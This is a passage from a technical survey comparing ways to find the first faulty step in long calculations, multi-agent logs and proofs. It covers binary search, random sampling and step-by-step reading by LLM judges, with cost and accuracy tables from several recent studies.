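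Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the decisive step more strictly. They imagine correcting a single action and rerunning the same agents from there, so the agents may still repeat their later mistakes. In the pen calculation, the first definition, taken literally, picks step 1, which the model corrected immediately. The stricter definition probably picks step 4, because a model that has the right number of pens would still throw away 10 of them instead of 10%. However, a rerun can succeed by chance.

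Labelling the logs took three experts 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

### Three ways to search the log

Zhang and colleagues compared three methods, using GPT-4o as the judge. In the first, the judge reads the whole log and names a step. In the second, it reads the log one step at a time, with the earlier steps in view, and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. The third is binary search. The table gives the share of logs in which the judge named the exact step, both when it had the right answer to the task and when it did not.

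| Method | Algorithm-built teams, with answer | Algorithm-built teams, without answer | Hand-built system, with answer | Hand-built system, without answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Without the answer, all three methods did worse than the 19.1% random baseline on the algorithm-built teams. But that baseline looks too high. The logs have 5 to 10 steps, with an average of 8.6 according to Xia and colleagues, so picking a step uniformly at random would be right at most 13% of the time. The 19.1% must come from some other way of guessing. Binary search does slightly better than the 13% expected by chance.

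The scores for the hand-built system are too low to rank the methods. Binary search found the right step in four of the 58 logs, and the best result in those columns was five.

On the hand-built system's logs, reading the whole log at once took about 17,000 tokens (the word fragments models read) per log, binary search about 35,000 and the step-by-step method about 88,000. The step-by-step judge rereads all earlier steps each time, so its token use grows with the square of the log's length. Zhang and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the judge reads the whole log to name the responsible agent, then checks only that agent's steps. This raised the score to 12.3% but took about 149,000 tokens.

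All three methods did worse on longer logs. Zhang and colleagues sorted the hand-built system's logs into five groups by length, and in the group with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero for every method. The methods were better at finding the approximate location of the faulty step. When any answer within five steps of the label counted as correct, binary search scored 36%, the step-by-step method 34% and reading the whole log 43%.

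### What the judge was asked at each halving

In Zhang and colleagues' prompt for binary search, the judge receives the task and the remaining log. It may output only "upper half" or "lower half", whichever is more likely to contain the most critical mistake. In their description of the algorithm, however, the judge reads only the first half of the remaining range and says whether it contains an error.

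The token counts suggest that the experiments used the prompt. A judge that reads the whole remaining range each time reads about two logs (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), while one that reads only the first half reads about one. Binary search took 2.03 times as many tokens as reading the log once.

Neither version is a state check, because the judge gets no intermediate state to test. It reads the steps and guesses where the mistake is, which is the task the search was supposed to make easier. The search doesn't reduce the amount of reading, just as it doesn't when the judge reads half of a derivation to look for a fault.

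Halving also removes context that the judge needs. If the search moves to the second half, the judge no longer has what the agents established in the first, and may flag a step that correctly uses an earlier result. If it moves to the first half, the judge loses the later steps that would show the mistake's consequences. The judge also has to choose a half even if it finds no mistake in either, and nobody checks the step where the search ends. In the ledger, checking that step reveals most wrong turns.

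These problems make each choice little better than a coin toss. The hand-built system's median log has 32 steps, so the search takes five halvings. If the judge picked the correct half 59% of the time, it would get all five choices right 7% of the time, about the score Zhang and colleagues measured. Random choices would succeed 3% of the time.

Binary search was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because only the other two methods' prompts asked the judge to give reasons. When Zhang and colleagues removed that request from the step-by-step prompt, the step-by-step method's accuracy on the algorithm-built teams fell by 4.4%.

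### The same methods with newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the three methods on the same logs with six newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They compared these methods with ECHO, which summarises the log at several levels of detail and combines the verdicts of several judges, and with their own method, DCFA. The table gives averages over the six models.

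| Method | Algorithm-built teams | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Step by step | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Binary search | 25.1% | 8.3% |
| ECHO | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

On the short logs, binary search and the step-by-step method each did better with three of the six models. On the long logs, the step-by-step method did better with all six. With GPT-5 as the judge, binary search found only 10% of the decisive errors in the long logs.

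In DCFA, a model first lists everything in the log that looks like a mistake, however minor, and draws a graph of the steps that led to each one and followed from it. It uses the graph and the full log to name a likely decisive error. A second model moves along the graph in both directions from that step and estimates, for each candidate, how much closer to the right answer the run would have come if the agents had got that step right. The estimate requires knowing the right answer. DCFA took about 300 seconds and 32,000 tokens per log, compared with 25 seconds and 12,000 tokens for binary search. Most of the gain came from the first stage, which took 32 seconds and 13,000 tokens on its own.

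Xia and colleagues also improved on the earlier methods, but they didn't rerun binary search. They had three evaluators review the judge's verdict, then trained the judge further on the evaluators' comments. This raised GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy from 19% to 33% on a test set from the algorithm-built teams.

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 1,243 failed runs of agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The runs average 73 messages. The judges knew that the run had failed but didn't have the right answer. One person labelled each run, using suggestions from Claude Opus 4.6, with the earliest decision that set the agent on the path to its wrong answer.

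| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Input tokens per run with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 38.3% | 28.8% | 32.1% | 69,000 |
| Step by step | 31.3% | 22.7% | 23.1% | 859,000 |
| Binary search | 39.0% | 29.1% | 32.8% | 203,000 |
| AgentRx | 36.9% | 32.2% | 35.4% | 80,000 |
| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 36.1% | 39.9% | 276,000 |

Binary search did about as well as reading the whole log at once. The difference was nine runs out of 1,243 with GPT-5.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.8, and four with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Binary search used about three times as many tokens, so it had no advantage with these judges.

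The step-by-step method, which had done best on the hand-built system's logs, came last with all three judges. It probably stopped too early because of false alarms, which were also a problem for the judges that saw one step at a time in the physics study. On a sample of 100 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about eight calls per run, although runs contain 37 tool calls on average and 46% of the labelled errors are in the final third.

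SearchAuditor, Liang and colleagues' own method, had the highest score with every judge. Three copies of the model read the whole run with different instructions. One looks for the error in its own way. Another starts from the conditions in the question that the answer fails to meet and works back to the decision that caused the failure. The third works forwards through the agent's decisions. A further call compares their reports with excerpts from the log and picks a step. On a sample of 300 runs, giving all three copies the same instructions lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points, and replacing the final comparison with a fixed voting rule lowered it by 4.7. AgentRx, an earlier method, has a model derive rules that the run should have obeyed and then judges the violations.

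No judge in these experiments checked randomly chosen steps. Zhang and colleagues' random baseline is a guess made without reading the log, and the step-by-step method checks the steps in order. We therefore can't tell from these results whether random step sampling would find more errors than binary search with the same judge and the same number of tokens.

### Searching by continuing the solution

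The second design replaces the judge with an experiment. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo and colleagues at Google used it to make training labels for a process reward model. They started from solutions with wrong final answers to problems whose right answers they knew. Their method, OmegaPRM, searches a solution of M steps as follows:

1. Cut the solution off after the middle step, m.
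2. Have a model complete the solution k times from that point.
3. If at least one completion reaches the right answer, treat the first m steps as correct and search the second half.
4. If none does, search the first half.
5. Repeat until one step remains, and label it the first error.

In the paper's example, the search tests completions from step 4, where a quarter succeed, then from step 6, where half succeed, and ends at step 7, where none succeed.

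Two earlier methods, Math-Shepherd and MiPS, ran completions from every step. For a solution of M steps with k completions per test, that takes k × M completions, while binary search takes about k × log2 M. With 64 steps and eight completions per test, binary search takes 48 completions instead of 512.

Luo and colleagues save further work by reusing the completions. Each wrong completion has its own first error, so it can be searched too. They prioritize short wrong completions that start from a state where most completions succeed, because these contain mistakes the model should have avoided. Repeating this builds a tree of partial solutions for each problem, and the researchers collected over 1.5 million step labels without human annotators.

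The resulting reward model weighted the votes when a model solved a problem several times. Gemini Pro's score rose from 51% to 69.4% on a set of 500 competition problems and from 86.4% to 93.6% on school arithmetic. These gains show that the labels are useful for training, although some of the improvement may come from the voting. The scores don't measure how often the search finds the step a person would call the first error.

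Later researchers adopted this account of the savings. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that estimating whether each step in a wrong solution is correct takes a lot of computation, and that binary search reduces the number of estimates. *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers math problems with images, describes tree-search methods such as OmegaPRM as the most effective way to produce step labels at scale.

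### What the continuation test measures

A state is recoverable if some continuation from it reaches the right answer. Recoverability is monotone, meaning that once a solution becomes unrecoverable, it stays that way. For example, if the state after step 41 is recoverable, so is the state after step 40, because a continuation from step 40 can begin with step 41.

Recoverability therefore avoids one weakness of ordinary state checks. In the eight-step calculation with the rounding at step 5, binary search with state checks ends at step 2. States 2 to 4 are wrong but still recoverable, because continuing correctly from them gives the right answer. A search for the last recoverable state ends at step 6, the error that made the final answer wrong. This originating error can differ from the first false claim in the solution.

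This reasoning assumes that the model continues without revising earlier steps. A model that can write "that was wrong" and start again can recover from any state before the finished answer, so its last recoverable state is just before the end, however early the mistake was.

### Weak models, strong models and chance

In practice, the test shows only whether at least one of k completions by a particular model succeeded, not whether any continuation could. Luo and colleagues assume no false positives or negatives when they describe the search, but both occur.

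Suppose a solution has 64 steps and its error is at step 40. The search first tests the state after step 32, which is sound. If the model is weak and the remaining problem is hard, every completion from that state may fail. The search then discards steps 33 to 64, including the faulty one, and ends at step 32 or earlier.

A strong model causes the opposite error. The search next tests the state after step 48, and that state is wrong. If one completion corrects the mistake, the search rules out the first 48 steps and places the fault in a later one.

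Running more completions reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. The table assumes that a completion succeeds 25% of the time from a sound state and 5% of the time from a wrong one. The search then makes six tests, four on sound states and two on wrong ones.

| Completions per test | Sound state fails the test | Wrong state passes the test | Search ends too early | Search finds step 40 | Search ends too late |
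|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 19% | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| 8 | 10% | 34% | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| 16 | 1% | 56% | 2% | 19% | 80% |
| 32 | 0.01% | 81% | 0.01% | 4% | 96% |

The cause is the rule that a single success is enough to pass. With 32 completions, a better rule is to pass a state only if at least four succeed. The search then finds step 40 about 77% of the time. But the right threshold depends on the problem and the model.

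Success rates can also rise partway through a solution, because a model that rarely finds the key idea may finish easily once the text contains it. A sound state just before that idea can therefore have a lower success rate than a wrong state after it, and then no single threshold separates sound states from wrong ones. On the hard problems that Yang and colleagues studied, states before and after the located error had almost identical success rates, so a threshold would not separate them.

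The text before the cut also influences the model. Liang and colleagues had the agent Kimi-K2.6 retry 213 runs it had failed. It solved 20 when it started from scratch and 12 when it resumed from the step that SearchAuditor had identified as faulty, with only a prompt to reconsider its approach. The researchers suggest that a resumed run keeps the reasoning that led to the failure. SearchAuditor probably misidentified some of the steps, and the numbers are small, but the result suggests that a state can seem unrecoverable because the text before it misleads the model.

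Finally, the test compares only final answers, so a completion can reach the right answer by luck or by bad reasoning. If a question has four options and the model guesses, at least one of eight completions will be right 90% of the time. Almost every state then passes, and the search ends near the last step wherever the error is.

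## Comparing the costs and combining the two methods

Without a direct experiment, a comparison of random sampling and binary search has to start from how much work each method takes. That depends on the length n, the number of faults k, the checker's error rate and the work needed for each of the two kinds of check. If all work is measured in step checks, the two kinds of check need only one parameter, s, the work needed for a state check. For example, s = 20 means a state check takes as much work as 20 step checks.

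If every check gives the right verdict, the 1,024-line ledger costs:

| Goal | Random sampling | Reading in order | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a single fault | 973 for a 95% chance | 512 on average | s (one state check on the conclusion) |
| Detect one of fifty faults | 59 for a 95% chance | 20 on average | s |
| Locate the single faulty step | 512 on average | 512 on average | 10s + 1 |
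| Locate one of fifty faulty steps | 20 on average | 20 on average | 10s + 1 |

With one fault, binary search is the cheapest way to locate it if a state check costs less than about 51 step checks. If checking a line takes five minutes, the checker can spend up to four and a quarter hours on each state check. With fifty faults, the limit is only 1.9 step checks. In general, binary search costs less than the other two methods if

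s < ((n + 1)/(k + 1) − 1) / log2 n.

The limit rises quickly with length. With one fault, it is about 25,000 step checks for a derivation of a million steps, but only about 1.3 for a solution of ten steps. Many of the solutions and logs that researchers have used to test language models are about that short, so even ideal state checks would have saved little on them. A state check that requires the judge to reread the earlier lines is far above the limit.

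The table also shows that one state check on the conclusion can replace 973 random step checks for detecting a single fault, but it misses any fault that leaves the conclusion correct.

Binary search also loses its advantage if the checker must choose all the checks in advance, for example to run them at the same time. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) points out that the number of checks then grows in proportion to the derivation's length instead of its logarithm. The ledger would need 1,023 state checks, about as many as the number of step checks needed to read all of it.

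### When checks are sometimes wrong

Suppose the ledger has one fault and both kinds of check are wrong 10% of the time, independently. A binary search that tracks the probability that each line is faulty then takes up to 33 state checks on average to identify the fault with 95% confidence.

Someone reading in order can keep a tally of passes and flags for each line. They move on when a line's passes outnumber its flags, and report the line when its flags lead by five. If they reach the end without reporting a line, they start again at the top with the old tallies, and move on from each line once its passes lead by one more than before. A sound line takes 1.25 checks per reading on average, and each reading misses the fault about 11% of the time. The method takes about 800 step checks and reports the right line about 99% of the time. The table shows results for the same rule at other error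 rates, with a larger lead required where the checks are less reliable.

| Error rate | Binary search (state checks, at most) | Reading in order (step checks) | Break-even price of a state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 512 | 51 |
| 10% | 33 | 800 | 24 |
| 20% | 59 | 1,430 | 24 |
| 30% | 131 | 3,230 | 25 |

Checking errors halve the break-even point, because every verdict in a binary search must be reliable, while a reader rechecks only the flagged lines. As the error rate rises further, the break-even point hardly changes, because both methods need about the same amount of extra repetition.

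With fifty faults and a 10% error rate, a lead of three flags is enough, and the reader finds a faulty line after about 31 step checks. Binary search still needs up to 33 state checks, so it is worthwhile only if a state check takes less work than a step check.

### Searching first and reading the rest

The checker can stop the binary search early and read the remaining lines in order. If r lines remain, this takes about r/2 step checks, and making one more state check first halves that. Another state check is therefore worth making if it takes less work than r/4 step checks. The table shows the average work needed to find the ledger's single fault with perfect checks, measured in step checks.

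| Price of a state check | Reading in order | Binary search to the end | Binary search, then reading | Lines left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 512 | 51 | 39 | 16 |
| 20 | 512 | 201 | 113 | 64 |
| 40 | 512 | 401 | 185 | 128 |
| 100 | 512 | 1,001 | 329 | 256 |
| 200 | 512 | 2,001 | 457 | 512 |

When a state check takes as much work as 100 step checks, a full binary search takes about twice as much work as reading the ledger, but two state checks followed by reading save more than a third of the work. State checks remain useful until each takes as much work as 256 step checks, five times the break-even point for a full search.

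### The better method in each case

The next table assumes a derivation of 1,024 steps, perfect checks, and a state check that takes as much work as 20 step checks. "Few" faults means one or two, and "many" means about fifty. A capable opponent is a second party that wants to expose a mistake and can either redo the work or read all of it.

| Conclusion known to be wrong? | States checkable? | Capable opponent? | Few faults | Many faults |
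|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | Binary search, then reading, because it takes about a quarter of the work of reading alone | Reading in order, because the first fault comes after about 20 lines |
| yes | yes | yes | Binary search over both parties' states, because the referee only compares them and makes one step check | The same, because the referee's work doesn't depend on the number of faults |
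| yes | no | no | Reading in order, because a search would mean rereading | Reading in order, for about 20 lines |
| yes | no | yes | The opponent names a step, because one step check can confirm it | The same |
| no | yes | no | A state check on the conclusion, then a search if it fails, because sampling would take 973 checks | Random sampling, because 59 checks have a 95% chance of a hit |
| no | yes | yes | Comparing the two final results, then a search if they differ | The same |
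| no | no | no | Reading everything, because a 95% sample would skip only 51 lines | Random sampling, with 59 checks |
| no | no | yes | The opponent names a step if it finds one, because the alternative is reading everything | Random sampling, because 59 checks are affordable and require no trust in the opponent |

The rows with an opponent apply only if at least one party is honest. An opponent who can only guess which half contains the fault doesn't count as capable.

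### Combined procedures

Often the checker doesn't know which case applies. Suppose a state check costs 40 step checks, and it is unclear whether the ledger has no fault, one fault or fifty. The checker can proceed as follows:

1. Check up to 59 random lines and stop if one fails.
2. If they all pass, check the final total, for 40.
3. If the total is wrong, use three state checks to narrow the fault to 128 lines, for 120.
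4. Read those lines in order, for about 64.

The combined method takes about 28 step checks on average with fifty faults and about 270 with one, compared with about 180 and 225 without sampling first. If the two cases are equally likely, sampling first saves about a quarter of the checks. If the ledger has no fault, sampling adds 59 checks.

If there is no independent record, the author can divide the ledger into 32 blocks of 32 lines and state the total after each. The checker then recomputes blocks in random order. Only the block with lines 673 to 704 fails, although all the later totals are wrong too.

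On average, the checker has to recompute 16.5 blocks. If recomputing a block takes as much work as 32 step checks, the total is 528 step checks, slightly more than reading in order. The method saves work only if recomputing a block takes less work than checking its lines, for example because a program can do it. If recomputing a block takes as much work as four step checks, finding the bad block takes the equivalent of 66 on average. The recomputed totals then replace the bank's record inside that block, and comparing five of them, at lines 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699, narrows the error to line 700.

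After each repair, the checker has to test the final total again and search for any remaining fault. If a state check takes as much work as reading 40 lines, each round of testing and searching takes up to 225 lines' worth of work, not counting the correction of later totals. Four rounds take up to 900 lines' worth, and five take up to 1,125, which is more than reading all 1,024 lines. A checker who expects five or more faults should therefore read the whole ledger, which also reveals faults that cancel out.

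With a 10% error rate, a plain search with ten state checks ends at line 700 only 35% of the time, but a few step checks on the line where it ends catch most of the failures. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* analyses a rule that repeats a check until one verdict is ahead by a set number. With a lead of two, the rule takes at most 2.5 checks on average and gives the right verdict about 99% of the time. If the line passes, the checker runs the search again. The whole procedure takes about 28 state checks and 7 step checks on average and ends at the right line 98% of the time, compared with up to 33 state checks for 95% confidence.

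*Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) describes a search that checks, before each halving, that the current range still contains the target. If the check fails, the search returns to the previous, larger range instead of starting again. Once only one position remains, that position has to pass a series of further checks before the search stops. The guarantee requires only a limit on how likely any particular sequence of errors is, so the errors don't have to be independent.

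Checking the steps around binary search's answer helps when the judge notices a fault near its source but not exactly there. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on long agent logs, reading the eleven steps around each answer could have found up to five times as many faults, if the reader recognised them.

A checker with some idea of where the fault is can start by giving some steps higher probabilities than others. *BISCEPTER* (2026), a method for finding the change that introduced a bug in large software systems, takes these probabilities from the project's past bugs. An earlier method scores each change by how suspicious the code it touched looks. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) reports that a search weighted by these scores took less work than ordinary bisection in 98% of the cases studied.

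### Systems that check long proofs coarsely, then finely

Recent systems for checking proofs written in prose also start with checks that take little compute, then use more on the parts that need it. Their detailed checks are step checks or checks of whole passages, not state checks.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes progressive verification, the method closest to binary search, which was designed for competition proofs. A language model first checks the whole proof. If it finds no error, further calls each focus on one half, then on one quarter, and so on. The method rejects the proof as soon as any call reports an error. Unlike binary search, it checks both halves, so a wrong verdict on one half can't exclude the other. With three levels, it makes at most seven checks per proof, and obviously bad proofs need only one.

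Huang and colleagues tested three levels with GPT-5-mini on 300 graded solutions to olympiad problems. Compared with one check of the whole proof, this raised the share of flawed proofs the model rejected from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 86%. Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. Among 20 proofs that GPT-5 rejected against the official grade, nine had a critical error, nine had a minor one, and the other two objections were baseless. Among 20 such rejections by Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 were baseless.

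They also found that taking a majority vote over repeated checks of the whole proof hardly helped. A judge that usually misses an error will miss it in most of the checks, so the majority will accept the faulty proof. If the judge rarely invents errors, a single report of an error is better evidence than the vote, so the method rejects a proof after one report.

The verifier was also useful for writing proofs. Gemini 3 Pro attempted the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which are worth 42 points in total, and revised its proofs whenever the verifier flagged a problem.

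| Method | Points | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 13 | 129,000 |
| Twelve checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressive verification with four levels | 22 | 985,000 |

This is a small test, but the progressive method did better with a quarter fewer tokens than repeated checks of the whole proof.

Progressive verification decides whether a proof is wrong, while Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, try to find the first faulty step. Their system works in three stages:

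1. A model splits the proof into small transitions, each with its assumptions and goal, and gives every transition a quick suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system takes the earliest transition that scores above 0.6, not the one with the highest score, together with a few transitions before it.
3. For these transitions only, it writes out exactly what has to be true and tests it with an arithmetic program or in Lean. It also checks that the Lean statement still means the same as the original claim.

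With GPT-5.4, the system correctly named the first faulty step, or correctly reported that there was none, for 81% of 350 olympiad-style proofs. The same model reading each proof once managed 72%. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75%. Splitting the proofs into finer steps mattered most. Accuracy on the olympiad set fell to 61%, below a single reading, when the system judged the original coarse steps, and to 71% when the check on the Lean translations was relaxed.

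*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also separates a broad search from a careful check. One component lists as many possible errors as it can, and another checks whether each one is real and invalidates the solution. Judging one specific error is easier than judging a whole solution.

A system can also check a proof in separate blocks, like the 32 blocks of the ledger. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite a proof as blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A separate call checks each block, assuming that the results it uses from other blocks are right, so the text per check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. On 16 research-level proofs with 24 errors that expert referees had found, one run of this method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, compared with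 54% when the model read each proof whole. With either method, about three-quarters of the reported errors were real. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, both methods missed about 40% of the errors after eight runs with a smaller model.

Elaborate checking procedures don't always beat simply checking a proof one sentence at a time. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an agent that writes a detailed justification for every step, splits steps that are too coarse, and investigates each flagged step again before rejecting the proof. On 21 research-level proofs, it rejected all ten flawed ones but also three of the eleven valid ones. The same underlying model, checking one sentence at a time, rejected nine flawed proofs and two valid ones. Both methods therefore judged 18 of 21 proofs correctly,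 compared with about 15 or 16 for a single check of the whole proof. In this small test, checking small pieces improved the total, while the extra procedure caught one more flawed proof but rejected one more valid one.
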